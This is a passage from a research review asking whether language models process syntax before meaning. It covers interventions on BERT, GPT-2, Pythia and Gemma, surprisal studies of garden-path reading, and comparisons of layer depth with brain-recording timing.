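With the original method, random removal did more damage than removing dependencies or the finer word classes, so those results aren't evidence about syntax in particular. With mean projection, the damage was smaller but much more specific, and restoring the labels almost fully repaired it. However, the new controls match only the number of directions removed. A direction that separates word classes probably accounts for more of the variation between vectors than a random one does, so removing 41 random directions may be less disruptive.

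A bigger limitation is that BERT could see the words it had to name, so a score of 94% mainly shows that a word's vector still identifies the word. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words, removing information about the 12 word classes lowered accuracy from 57% to 33%, while the control lowered it only to 55%. Accuracy fell most on function words. It dropped from 78% to 4% on conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. In the sentences the researchers inspected, BERT replaced *and* with *rotate* and *of* with *say*. BERT could no longer identify what kind of word belonged in the gap, but naming a missing word doesn't test whether it computed the sentence's meaning. The researchers also removed the information after the last layer, so no later layer remained that could have used it to compute meaning.

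Elazar and colleagues came closer to the ideal test by removing a property at an earlier layer and letting the rest of BERT run. When they left the words visible and removed word class in the first seven layers, later layers largely rebuilt it, and probe accuracy there fell by only 6 to 13 percentage points. When they hid the words and removed word class at layer 2, the later layers never recovered it. Probe accuracy was between 33% and 42%, compared with 32% for always guessing the most common class. The difference is probably because a visible word is a good guide to its own class. BERT has to infer a hidden word's class from context, and it seems to need the word-class information from early layers to do so.

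Elazar and colleagues also measured how much each removal worsened the final word predictions. For visible words, the loss was greatest at layer 11, both for word classes (41 points) and for the names of people, places and organisations (31 points). They take this as partly contradicting the pipeline, which puts word class early. But a removal at layer 11 leaves BERT only one layer to compensate, so the peak may show where BERT can no longer compensate rather than where it processes word classes. For hidden words, the losses peaked around layer 3 for word classes (with another peak at layer 12), at layer 4 for names, and at layers 5 to 7 for phrase boundaries, whereas the pipeline puts phrases before names.

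After each removal, the researchers probed the later layers only for the property they had removed. They could have run a small version of the two-way test by removing word classes at layer 2 and probing for names at layer 8, and then doing the reverse.

### Changing the parse instead of removing it

A subtler intervention is to take a sentence with two possible structures and change the structure in the model's vectors while keeping the words the same. In *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022) used sentences such as *The girl saw the boy with the telescope*. They trained a probe to predict the syntax tree from BERT's vectors. They then adjusted the vectors in small steps until the probe predicted the tree they wanted, and ran the remaining layers on the adjusted vectors.

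Earlier attempts of this kind had found no effect on a version of BERT trained to answer questions. Tucker and colleagues suspected that BERT stores syntax more than once, so a probe might read one copy while the model uses another. To test this, they estimated how much information each half of a word's vector contains about the word's depth in the syntax tree. In the original BERT, the first half contained 2.2 nats (a unit of information), the second half 2.6, and the whole vector 2.7, so most of the information is in both halves. They therefore used a dropout probe, which is trained with a random part of the vector hidden at each step. This forces the probe to learn from all the copies.

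When the researchers used dropout probes to edit the syntax tree in the model's vectors, its answers changed. In one test, the model read *I saw the men and the women were tall* and was asked *Who was tall?* It became more likely to name the men when the researchers pushed the vectors towards a tree in which the men were also tall, and less likely when they pushed towards the other tree. Answers to *Who had the telescope?* also changed, but less. In another test, the researchers gave the model the correct tree at layer 4 for 288 sentences like *The person saw the keys by the cabinet which was green*, and its answers to *What was green?* improved. Edits also tended to have more effect in earlier layers. This would be expected if the model had already used the syntax before the later layers, though a late edit also has fewer layers in which to act.

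Of all these interventions, this one comes closest to showing that meaning depends on syntax, because the outcome is an answer about who was tall or what was green. General damage can't explain the result, because edits towards two different trees pushed the answers in opposite directions. But the edits may have changed more than syntax. A vector for *telescope* that attaches it to *the boy* may also contain the information that the boy has it. If the probe used that information to predict the tree, the edit would have written the answer into the vectors directly.

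The same method had almost no effect on two BERT models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. No edit shifted their probabilities by more than one percentage point. One of the models had scored 99% on sentences designed to catch models that ignore syntax, such as *The doctor near the actor danced*, which doesn't imply that the actor danced. Either this model solves the task without the kind of syntactic information that the probes detect, or the dropout probes still missed the copy of that information it uses.

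In left-to-right models, the structure has to develop word by word. Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models*, described this process in terms of a parser that keeps a stack of unfinished pieces of the tree. At each step, the parser either links the top two pieces, in either direction, or waits for the next word. They trained probes to predict these steps from GPT-2's vectors, then moved the vectors towards one of two analyses of a fragment such as *Even though the band left the party*. In one analysis, the band left the party, and a main clause still has to follow. In the other, *the party* is the subject of the main clause, so the sentence can continue with *went on*.

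Moving the vectors at layer 2 of the smaller GPT-2 towards the second analysis made continuations like *went on* about eight times as likely. But only one of the three types of probe had the expected effect, and Eisape and colleagues call the effects small in absolute terms. They also tested continuations that fit both analyses, which should have become more likely whichever way the vectors moved, and continuations that fit neither, which should have stayed equally likely. These results were harder to interpret. Removing syntax from BERT had shown only that word prediction suffers. This experiment shows that a specific analysis can guide which words GPT-2 predicts, although it didn't test GPT-2's interpretation of the sentence.

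### Inside a garden path

Both studies started from a syntax tree and looked for it in the model. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2024) instead started from the model's own features and asked which ones determine how it reads a garden-path sentence. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a vector as a long list of features, only a few of which are active for any given word. They mainly studied Pythia-70m, which has only six layers, and repeated the work on Google's larger Gemma-2-2b.

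One of their fragments was *After the politician signed the bill*. A comma would make *the bill* the object of *signed*, while *was* would make it the subject of a new clause. For each feature, Hanna and Mueller estimated how much the difference between the probabilities of these two continuations would change if the feature were set to zero. They inspected the 65 most influential features. Most were in the lowest layers and detected single words, including *the*, even though it favours neither reading. The higher layers had features for subjects, for objects and for the ends of clauses.

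These higher features control the preferred reading. Pythia normally prefers the object reading, but the preference reversed when Hanna and Mueller switched off the object features at *bill*, turned up the subject features, and made the clause end at *signed*. Changing the same number of random features had no effect. They also produced the opposite reversal with *The guitarist knew the song*, where Pythia normally expects a new clause.

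The two readings also coexist. On average, more than half of the inspected features for each reading were active at once, and a separate probe gave some probability to both readings at every layer except the last, where it worked poorly. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) examines the hypothesis that such sentences surprise models less than people because models keep more analyses open.

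The progression from word detectors to subjects and objects is an order within syntax. Hanna and Mueller drew diagrams connecting the lower features to the higher ones, but did not test what each connection does. The features also only partly explain the model's behaviour. On a scale where 1 means the selected features alone reproduce the model's preference, the features scored 0.20 for the *knew* sentences and 3.48 for the *signed* sentences.

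To test whether a model revises its first reading, Hanna and Mueller gave Gemma complete sentences such as *The boy fed the chicken smiled* and asked whether the boy fed the chicken. Gemma answered 83% of these questions correctly for one type of sentence and 71% for the other. It should have reused the earlier subject and object features if it repaired its first analysis, or built new syntactic ones if it analysed the sentence again, but Hanna and Mueller found neither. The features behind the answers overlapped with the earlier ones by at most 0.2%, and changing the earlier features had little effect. Many of the features that mattered just made *yes* or *no* more likely, and some of them were active on words like *certainly*.

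This is the best evidence against a general dependence of meaning on syntax, because the features that determined the grammatical reading barely affected the answers about meaning. But the result from BERT's two half-vectors suggests that BERT stores syntax several times. If Gemma does too, the answers may have relied on a copy outside the chosen features.

*Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (Ding, 2026) shows that a mistaken first analysis can still affect larger models after the sentence ends. In *While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods*, a left-to-right model computes its vectors for *the deer* before it reaches *ran*, and it can't go back and change them. Ding followed such sentences with fragments like *While the nurse washed the baby*. In all 22 models tested on the main set of sentences, the mistaken analysis of *the deer* as the object of *hunted* made the model more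 likely to treat *the baby* as an object. On average, the effect was about three quarters as strong as after a sentence in which *the deer* really was the object.

Ding then replaced the vectors for *the deer*, at every layer, with those from a version that had a comma after *hunted*. This left 37% of the effect on average across nine models, and almost none in the two largest (32 and 70 billion parameters). Replacing the vectors for *ran into the woods* left the effect intact, although those vectors reflect the corrected analysis. So these models revise by adding a second analysis at later words, while the first remains available. In two of the models, replacing the vectors for *the deer* in only the upper half of the layers left the effect unchanged, so this grammatical information must reach later words from lower or middle layers.

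A probe classified *the deer* as a subject or an object from its vectors with at least 96% accuracy. Shifting the vectors in the direction the probe used reduced the effect more than random shifts did, but only in three of seven models. The information the models use is apparently spread over more directions than the probe needs.

Ding also asked the models whether the man hunted the deer. Sentences that left a stronger grammatical trace did not produce more wrong answers. The correlation ranged from −0.30 to 0.15 in the ten models that could answer the control questions. This agrees with Hanna and Mueller's result for Gemma and makes it less likely that their negative finding was due only to missed features.

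### Deleting and swapping layers

Changing the order of a model's layers usually doesn't ruin its predictions, which suggests that most layers don't need the finished output of the one below. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted one layer at a time or swapped two neighbouring layers in four GPT-2 models and four Pythia models. The models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy without any retraining. However, deleting or moving the first layer made the predictions useless, and swapping the last two layers in Pythia did similar damage. In the middle of the network, swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one.

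The residual stream explains how this is possible. If u₁ and u₂ are the contributions of two neighbouring layers to a vector h, the normal and swapped results are

normal: h + u₁(h) + u₂(h + u₁(h)),

swapped: h + u₂(h) + u₁(h + u₂(h)).

Swapping two neighbouring layers leaves the output unchanged if neither uses what the other adds. The small effect of a swap suggests that many neighbouring layers in the middle of the model hardly depend on each other. Lad and colleagues also suspect that models contain many short, partly redundant paths through the layers, so losing one rarely matters.

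This rules out a sequence in which each layer performs one indispensable step, but a coarser sequence is still possible. If layers 5 to 10 handled grammar and layers 15 to 20 handled meaning, swapping layers 8 and 9 would still leave grammar before meaning. A direct test would move a block of early layers after a block of later ones. Lad and colleagues themselves propose four overlapping stages: combining neighbouring tokens, building features, forming predictions and sharpening them. They place a shift from syntactic to semantic features within the second stage, but they took this idea from earlier research and did not test it.

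Their accuracy figures are also averages over a million tokens of ordinary text. Many words are predictable from their neighbours or the topic, so swapping layers could disrupt the few predictions that depend on a passive or a distant subject while barely changing the average. Repeating the swaps with sentences like *Maria was thanked by her doctor* would show whether layer order matters more when meaning depends on grammar.

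### Which dependences have causal support?

The evidence for dependence on syntax is strongest for word prediction. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) extends this evidence across languages. It trains an intervention to find which part of a model's vectors controls a phenomenon such as subject-verb agreement in one language, then shows that changing the same part can control that phenomenon in another. *Causal Drawbridges* (2026) uses a similar method for syntactic islands, parts of a sentence that a question word can't easily refer into. As a control, it trains a second intervention on the same sentences with the labels reversed.

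A component that looks syntactic may have little effect on a model's behavior. Some attention heads, the units that carry out attention within a layer, reliably link verbs to their subjects. Timkey (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, compared the effects of interfering with these heads and with random heads, and found a significant difference on only one of two measures.

Researchers have rarely studied syntax and meaning in the same causal experiment. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) learned a transformation that divides the vectors of GPT-2 and Pythia models into a syntactic part, a semantic part and a remainder. At every depth, sentences with the same structure were close together in the syntactic part, and paraphrases were close together in the semantic part. But Saha and colleagues tested the language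 models only by looking for similar sentences. They removed parts and measured the damage only in small networks trained on other tasks. Two kinds of information can occupy separate parts of a vector at every layer even if an earlier layer used one to compute the other, just as the two answers in the second toy network were separate numbers.

The main evidence that meaning depends on syntax is still the change in BERT's answers about who was tall and who had the telescope. The negative results from the two inference models and from Gemma suggest that the dependence varies with the task and the model. One possible explanation, which doesn't fit easily with Gemma's results, is that models use grammar when a question requires it and rely on other clues when they can. *The boy fed the chicken smiled* should require grammar, but Gemma answered most of those questions correctly without relying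 much on the syntactic features that Hanna and Mueller had found.

Probes provide the only evidence for the longer chain in the BERT pipeline, from word classes through phrases and semantic roles to reference. None of these studies removed information about phrases and then tested semantic roles, or removed information about roles and then tested reference. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (2025) finds information about semantic roles in many of BERT's attention heads, but only weakly in its vectors, and does not establish whether the heads influence the model's predictions. Whether syntax depends on meaning is also untested. BERT's answers about the telescope show that syntax can affect meaning, but not whether meaning had already helped to choose the syntax, so they are consistent with both an interactive process and a syntax-first one.

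## Does depth in a model correspond to time in a person?

A language model works through its layers one after another, and a person takes a few hundred milliseconds to make sense of a word. Some researchers therefore match early layers to the first moments after a word appears, and late layers to later moments. *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues, 2025) calls layers a natural counterpart to the stages of human comprehension and cites the BERT pipeline in support. If layers do correspond to these stages, a model that processes grammar in earlier layers than meaning predicts that people also process grammar first. Without that correspondence, even a strict order in the model would be little evidence in the dispute between syntax-first and interactive theories.

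### What the comparison requires

A model processes every word with the same number of layers. GPT-2 XL, for example, applies 48 layers to both *The* and *fell* in *The horse raced past the barn fell*. A reader, however, can stay longer on *fell* or go back to *raced*. So if layers stand for moments, either each layer must stand for more time at a hard word, or the extra time must come from something the layers don't model.

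The comparison also needs a way to separate the processing of one word from the processing of the next. In continuous speech, the next word has often begun before the N400 peaks, so brain activity at any moment mixes late processing of one word with early processing of another. If interactive theorists are right, the early response to a word can also draw on the late results of processing the previous word, which can't happen in a left-to-right model.

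A layer's number also doesn't measure time. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers and GPT-2 XL has 48, so researchers usually compare models by relative depth, treating layer 6 of the first like layer 24 of the second. But there is no reason to expect a model's middle layer to match the midpoint of a person's processing time. Most tests look only for a shared order, with deeper layers matching later human responses.

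A weaker version of the assumption is that people take longer to process inputs that a model resolves only in its deeper layers. This version compares the total effort of a person and a model, without matching individual layers to moments in the person's processing.

### What a single pass leaves out

Most comparisons with reading use *surprisal*, the negative logarithm of a word's probability given the words before it:

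surprisal(w) = −log₂ p(w | preceding words).

According to surprisal theory, which John Hale and Roger Levy developed, the effort of reading a word grows in proportion to its surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability in context. A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,000 has about 10 bits. In this theory, readers slow down at *fell* because it is improbable after *The horse raced past the barn*, and no separate process of repairing the first interpretation is needed to explain the delay. If surprisal explained all of the difficulty, a language model could predict it in one pass through a fixed number of layers.

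Huang, Arehalli and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale benchmark yields no evidence that language model surprisal explains syntactic disambiguation*, tested the theory on 2,000 people. The participants pressed a key to reveal each word of sentences such as these:

- *The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm.*
- *The girl found the lamb remained relatively calm.*
- *When the girl attacked the lamb remained relatively calm.*

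Each ambiguous sentence has an unambiguous counterpart, such as *The girl who was fed the lamb remained relatively calm*, so the researchers could compare reading times for the same words. Each person also read 40 ordinary sentences, which the researchers used to work out how many milliseconds each bit of surprisal adds to reading time. If each bit adds 2 milliseconds, and *remained* has 5 more bits of surprisal in the ambiguous sentence, the theory predicts a slowdown of 10 milliseconds.

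People slowed down far more than predicted, whether the surprisal came from an LSTM or a transformer. Both models also failed to predict which constructions people would find hardest, and they only partly explained why some sentences of the same type were harder than others. Huang and colleagues concluded that predicting the next word is probably not enough to explain how people process syntax.

Pressing a key for each word hides whether people are pausing or would like to go back. Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, therefore used the same materials in an eye-tracking study of 368 people. They compared the results with 409 sets of surprisal values, from models of many sizes and several designs. The table gives the effect of ambiguity at the word that resolves it, averaged over the three constructions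 above:

| Effect of ambiguity | People | Largest prediction from a model |
|---|---|---|
| Reading time when the eyes then move forward | 17 ms | 12 ms |
| Frequency of jumps back to earlier words | +92% | +8% |
| Time until readers move on, when they jump back first | 313 ms | 29 ms |

Surprisal roughly predicts how long people look at the word if they read on without going back, but it doesn't predict most of the rereading. The gap is even wider at the following word, where the figure is 584 milliseconds for people and at most 29 for a model.

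Converting surprisal to reading time on a different scale wouldn't fix the theory. Timkey and colleagues compared words with the same GPT-2 surprisal, between 12 and 15 bits, in ordinary and garden-path sentences. When readers jumped back, they took 802 milliseconds to move on in the ordinary sentences and 1,840 in the garden-path ones. No single function of surprisal can predict both times. Much larger surprisal values are also unrealistic. Even at a generous 12.4 milliseconds per bit, predicting an extra 420 milliseconds would require a difference of 34 bits, so the word would have to be about 17 billion times less probable in the ambiguous sentence. The highest surprisal of any word in the test sentences was 25 bits.

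*An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) argues that surprisal from some possible network could explain garden-path effects. This is compatible with the failure of all 409 sets of values, because those came from existing models. But in Timkey and colleagues' calculation, such a network would need either much larger differences in surprisal or a greater slowdown per bit in ordinary sentences.

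These results limit how closely depth in a model can correspond to time in a person. People respond to a garden-path sentence partly by rereading earlier words, and a forward pass has no equivalent of rereading. At best, the layers could correspond to the processing that happens before a reader decides to go back.

### Surprisal at every layer

Huang and Timkey took surprisal from the last layer. Kuribayashi and colleagues calculated it at every layer using the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final step directly to a vector from an intermediate layer, skipping the layers in between, to get a probability for each possible next word. A variant called the *tuned lens* first adjusts the vector with a correction that researchers train separately for each layer, so that the layer's predictions resemble the model's final ones.

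The researchers used 21 models with up to 66 billion parameters and 15 sets of human data. The data came from eye-tracking, self-paced reading, N400 recordings and the maze task, in which people see two words and choose the one that continues the sentence. For each layer, the researchers measured how much adding its surprisal improved a regression that already included word length, word frequency and the surprisal of the two preceding words.

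The clearest comparisons use the same text with different measures. The table shows the improvement with the tuned lens, averaged over models and multiplied by 1,000. Numbers are comparable only within a row.

| Text and measure | First fifth of layers | Second | Third | Fourth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Stories, self-paced reading | 16.9 | 14.5 | 11.4 | 8.1 | 6.3 |
| Natural Stories, maze task | 9.7 | 17.6 | 24.2 | 32.9 | 39.6 |
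| UCL sentences, first-pass gaze | 16.3 | 14.5 | 11.9 | 9.5 | 5.6 |
| UCL sentences, N400 | 11.3 | 6.1 | 16.2 | 29.5 | 37.1 |

Early layers fit self-paced reading and first-pass gaze best, while late layers fit the N400 and the maze task best. Kuribayashi and colleagues describe this as early layers matching fast responses and late layers matching slow ones. A regression over more than 15,000 combinations of data, model and layer supported the pattern, as did repeating the analysis with only the last words of sentences and clauses.

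The pattern has exceptions. With the logit lens, the first fifth of the layers fitted the N400 best for the UCL sentences. In another set of sentences, the last layers fitted gaze durations best with either lens. When Kuribayashi and colleagues added slower measures, including the P600 and the time people spend on a word when they return to it, they could not confirm the link between depth and speed. The P600 should have fitted the pattern easily, since it starts after the N400 peaks.

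*Probing for Reading Times* (2026) found that in mGPT, a multilingual model, the vectors that best predicted eye movements came from layers 1 to 10, but surprisal from the logit lens tended to predict them best in the last layers. The multilingual models that Kuribayashi and colleagues tested also tended to match readers best at later layers than the English ones did. So which layers best match a reader depends on the kind of model and on whether one uses vectors or surprisal.

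Kuribayashi and colleagues suggest an explanation that doesn't involve time. They compared each layer's surprisal with estimates from a simple model that uses only the previous word and from their most accurate language model. Surprisal from deeper layers was less similar to the simple model's (r = −0.92) and more similar to the accurate model's (r = 0.95), so deeper layers make more use of context. The maze task also requires more use of context than ordinary reading, because people can reject the wrong word only by checking it against the sentence so far. Late layers would then fit the maze task well even if people chose each word instantly.

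A later study by Kuribayashi and others supports this interpretation. According to *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles* (2026), it found that shallower layers better capture natural reading, while deeper layers better capture difficulty in syntactically demanding sentences. So the type of sentence can change which layers fit best.

### How many layers does a decision take?

Evidence from tasks other than reading supports the weaker assumption, that inputs which take a model more layers also take people more time. In *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025) studied 18 language models, with up to 405 billion parameters, and two vision models. The study covered six domains: recalling capital cities, recognising capital cities, classifying animals, overcoming gender stereotypes, judging logical arguments and recognising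 distorted pictures.

Many of the questions had a tempting wrong answer. For example, people asked for the capital of Illinois may think of Chicago before Springfield. Hu and colleagues used the logit lens to compare the probabilities of the two answers at each layer. They recorded how strongly a model favoured the wrong answer before its final output, and the layer from which the right answer was consistently more probable. On the capitals questions, a model with 13 billion parameters gave the wrong answer a higher probability in its middle layers and the right one a higher probability later. The wrong answer was more probable throughout the smallest model, while the right one was more probable throughout the largest.

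The team then tried to predict how people behaved. In one experiment, for example, 56 people typed the names of capitals while a program logged every keystroke, including corrections. The team also used data from an existing experiment in which 108 people classified animals with a mouse while a computer recorded its path. In many cases, measures taken across all the layers improved predictions of accuracy, response time or hesitation, even when the regression already included the model's final probabilities. Larger models were not always better at predicting behavior.

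These experiments studied decisions, and none measured how people read sentences. Hu and colleagues say that they compare overall summaries of processing and don't try to match particular layers with particular moments. Naming the capital of Illinois can be hard for both a model and a person even if they go through different steps.

Riccio and Maturo (2026), in *The Depth of a Prediction*, brought the idea to reading. For each word, they tracked surprisal through the layers with the tuned lens and calculated where it changed most. If s(i) is the surprisal after layer i in a model with L layers, then

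D = Σ v(i) × |s(i) − s(i−1)| / Σ |s(i) − s(i−1)|, where v(i) = (i − ½) / L.

They call D the *resolution depth*. It runs from 0 to 1 and is much like the expected layer, but it describes a single word. Suppose a model has four layers. If a word's surprisal goes from 10 to 4, then to 3, and stays there, D is 0.16. If it goes from 10 to 9, 8, 4 and 3, D is 0.55. Both words end with the same surprisal, but the second word's surprisal takes more layers to fall.

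Riccio and Maturo applied this to ten models and eight collections of English reading data with 81,957 words. At equal surprisal, people read words with a higher D, and the words after them, more slowly. D no longer improved predictions of reading time when the researchers shuffled the order of the layers, so the course of the computation does seem to matter. But D improved predictions by only about 2% as much as surprisal did. The result for GPT-2 came almost entirely from one collection, and the result for the Pythia models from another. Across the eight collections, the average gain was not distinguishable from zero (95% interval −0.42 to 0.56, in thousandths of a unit of log-likelihood per word).

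The words that models settled on only in late layers tended to be short and common. In one collection, the most frequent of these included *and*, *in* and *a*, which often begin a new phrase. Riccio and Maturo suggest that such a word depends on the wider context because the nearest words are not enough to determine it. As in the maze task, models seem to use more context at greater depth.

### From layers to brain recordings

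An *encoding model* is a regression that predicts recorded brain activity from a language model's vectors. If x₁ to x_K are the numbers that represent a word, the predicted activity at one place in the brain is

ŷ = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_K x_K.

Researchers estimate the weights w and the constant b from one part of a recording, predict the rest, and calculate the correlation between predicted and actual activity. As with a probe, a good prediction shows only that the language model and the brain share information, which the brain may compute quite differently.

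*Causal Graph in Language Model Rediscovers Cortical Hierarchy in Human Narrative Processing* (He and Toyoizumi, 2023) used vectors from the layers of language models to predict fMRI recordings of 345 people listening to stories. For a model with 12 layers, the average correlation was 0.027 at layer 1, 0.035 at layer 5, 0.043 at layer 9 and 0.040 at layer 12. These values are low but well above chance. The best predictions came from a layer past the middle, as in much earlier work. But each fMRI image covered 1.5 seconds, so the researchers had to average the vectors of all the words spoken in that time.

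EEG is fast enough to follow single words. In *Investigating the Timescales of Language Processing with EEG and Language Models*, Turco and Houghton (2024) tested how vectors from layers 0 and 8 of GPT-2 relate to EEG recordings of 33 people listening to a chapter of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. The two layers related to brain activity at different times. Layer 8 had a stronger negative relation at around 200 milliseconds and a positive one after 600, which resembles a P600. But layer 0 also had late effects, although its vectors contain no context. The study is preliminary, and comparing two layers can't establish an order.

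### A podcast and 48 layers

The most detailed test is in *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain* (Goldstein, Ham and colleagues, 2025). Nine people with epilepsy, who had electrodes on the surface of the brain for medical reasons, listened to a 30-minute podcast. These recordings, called electrocorticography, show precisely when and where brain activity occurs. The researchers measured activity at 70 to 200 cycles per second, which reflects the firing of nearby nerve cells.

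They gave the same podcast to GPT-2 XL and reduced each layer's vector for each word to 50 numbers. They then fitted a separate encoding model for every electrode, every layer and every *lag*, the time between the start of the word and the brain activity being predicted. The lags ran from 2 seconds before the word began to 2 seconds after, in steps of 25 milliseconds. For each layer, they looked for the lag that gave the best prediction.

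In the inferior frontal gyrus, a region of the lower frontal lobe that includes Broca's area, layer 22 predicted activity best overall. Early layers predicted best near the start of the word, and deeper layers progressively later. The table gives the rank correlation between a layer's number and the lag at which it predicts best. A value of 1 would mean that each layer peaks later than the one below it.

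| Region | Electrodes | Words GPT-2 predicted correctly | Words it failed to predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle superior temporal gyrus | 28 | −0.24 | −0.10 |
| Anterior superior temporal gyrus | 13 | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| Inferior frontal gyrus | 46 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Temporal pole | 6 | 0.96 | 0.72 |

A word counted as correctly predicted if GPT-2 ranked it as the most probable next word, and as a failure if it was not among the five most probable. The middle superior temporal gyrus, near the areas that first process sound, showed no clear order for either group of words. In the temporal pole, at the front of the temporal lobe, the peaks for correctly predicted words ranged from about 100 milliseconds before the word for layer 1 to about 400 milliseconds after it for layer 48. The overall pattern also appeared with Llama 2, a newer model.

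The evidence is weaker than these strong correlations suggest, because the 48 layers are far from 48 independent observations. The residual stream gives neighbouring layers similar vectors, so they tend to peak at similar lags. A separate analysis that allowed for differences between electrodes and patients is more reassuring. It also found that deeper layers peaked later, though it still had only six electrodes in the temporal pole.

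The middle layers predicted brain activity best, so the early and late layers might have predicted it only because they resemble the middle ones. To check this, Goldstein and colleagues removed the part of each layer's vector that lay along the best layer's vector. The order in the inferior frontal gyrus remained.

### The word before

A more serious problem is how the researchers obtained the vectors. People can't know a word before they hear it, so Goldstein and colleagues took each word's vectors from the previous word's position, before GPT-2 had received the word itself and while it was predicting what came next. For *doctor* in *Maria thanked her doctor*, they would have used the vectors at *her*. The early layers there mostly contain information about *her*, while the late layers contain the model's prediction of *doctor*.

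This could produce an order in time even if the brain did not work in stages. The podcast has about 5,000 words in 30 minutes, or one every 360 milliseconds. Suppose the brain responds to each word only once, 250 milliseconds after the word begins. A vector about the previous word would then predict activity best about 110 milliseconds before the current word starts, and a vector about the current word would do so 250 milliseconds after. Early layers would therefore peak 360 milliseconds before late ones. The gap in the temporal pole was about 500 milliseconds, so this could account for much of it.

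To test this possibility, Goldstein and colleagues created 10,000 sets of artificial layers by mixing the vectors of the first and last layers in changing proportions, then repeated the analysis with them. The real layers showed a significantly stronger relation between depth and time. This rules out the simplest version, in which the middle layers are just weighted averages of the first and last.

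But the change from one word to the next needn't be a weighted average. GPT-2's prediction might settle at layer 10 for an easy word and at layer 40 for a hard one, as the results of Riccio and Maturo suggest. Across many words, the vectors would then shift gradually from the previous word to the current one, but not along a straight line between the first and last layers. The control doesn't rule this out. Goldstein and colleagues write that activity before a word begins could reflect either a prediction of that word or what remains of the earlier context, and that their method can hardly separate the two.

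The results for words that GPT-2 failed to predict add to the doubt. For these words, the late layers contain a wrong guess instead of the word people heard. In the anterior superior temporal gyrus, the order disappeared, which suggests that it had depended on which word the late layers represented. In the inferior frontal gyrus, the order was just as strong as before, which is the hardest result to explain by neighbouring words. A fairer test of that region would take the vectors from the word's own position and include the neighbouring words in the regression.

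*Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language*, which also used brain recordings from epilepsy patients during a 30-minute story, found that the layer that best matched the recordings was relatively earlier in larger models and varied between brain regions. The same relative depth therefore can't stand for the same stage of human processing in every model.

### Several words in one patch of cortex

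If depth corresponds to time, we would hope to find brain tissue passing from one level of language to the next. Gadonneix, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for this at a much finer scale in *Temporal structure of the language hierarchy within small cortical patches*. They analysed recordings from two people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which gradually takes away control of the muscles. Each person had grids of 64 electrodes, 3.2 millimetres wide, in the motor cortex or the inferior frontal gyrus. The two participants attempted to say about 20,000 sentences in total.

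The same small patches of the brain contained information about speech sounds, syllables and words. About nine of the ten best electrodes in a grid were the same for all three levels. Information about a word lasted about a second longer than information about a speech sound and overlapped with information about the words before and after. The pattern of activity that represents a word changes over time, which apparently keeps successive words from interfering with one another.

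In these patches, then, activity at any moment reflects more than one level and more than one word. This makes the neighbouring-word problem more serious, because a regression can predict that activity from information about several words. The overlap is still compatible with an order of peaks, because overlapping activity can peak at different times.

However, the recordings come from speaking, and a speaker starts with a meaning and ends with sounds. We would therefore expect words to become detectable before speech sounds, as they did, but this order may not hold for listeners. The study included only two patients and did not examine syntax. The grids in the inferior frontal gyrus also contained much weaker information than those in the motor cortex, so they reveal little about the region where Goldstein and colleagues found their most consistent order.

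### Grammar and meaning, or more and more context?

If later brain activity does match deeper layers, the match could reflect a step from grammar to meaning, but it could also reflect a growing use of context, much as Peters and colleagues suggested for the order of tasks in their networks. The analysis by Kuribayashi and colleagues fits the second explanation well. The correlation between layer number and lag does not show what the layers contain.

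Goldstein and colleagues also tested four sets of linguistic features in place of GPT-2's layers: speech sounds, the meaningful parts of words, syntax and meaning. They asked whether these predicted brain activity in that order. All four had some relation to the activity, but the researchers found no significant order in time. They conclude that language models capture the timing of comprehension better than this traditional hierarchy does.

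This is the study's most direct result on syntax and meaning, and it doesn't favour a pipeline, but the test is weak. With only four levels, even a fairly regular order could fail to reach significance. The syntactic features included the word classes of each word's parent and dependents, some of which listeners had not heard yet. The features for meaning came from a program trained to recognise names, so they may represent the meaning of ordinary words poorly. Goldstein and colleagues accept that other versions might do better, and cite research that casts doubt on a neat order of linguistic functions across layers.

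One could separate the effects of grammar and context by comparing words that depend on equally distant context and are equally surprising. For some words, the context would settle a grammatical question, such as whether *her* is a possessive, and for others a question of meaning, such as whether *bank* refers to money or a river. If the grammatical cases still matched earlier layers and earlier brain activity, the distance of the context alone could not explain the match.

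Evidence from difficult sentences goes against a simple match between depth in a model and time in a person. If early layers handled grammar and corresponded to early moments in reading, grammatical difficulty should appear in early layers and quick responses. Yet deeper layers fit syntactically demanding sentences better, and the largest slowdown from a garden path comes when readers go back. *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty* (2026) argues that this difficulty depends on how much a new word changes the probabilities of the possible sentence structures, leaving out the words themselves, which would make the late difficulty grammatical. A syntax-first theorist can agree, since repair also comes late in the garden-path theory. But grammar would then be involved at both the beginning and the end of the process, so a match between a late layer and a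 late response could reflect grammar as easily as meaning.

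## Can model layers separate syntax from meaning in the brain?

Researchers also use layers to find where the brain processes syntax and meaning. They fit an encoding model for each layer and each brain region, find the layer that best predicts the region's activity, and infer what the region processes from what they think that layer encodes. Most of these studies use fMRI, which can locate activity to within a few millimetres.

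### From a layer to a region

Written out, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A certain layer carries mainly meaning.
2. Vectors from that layer predict activity in a certain brain region better than vectors from any other layer.
3. Therefore, the region processes meaning.

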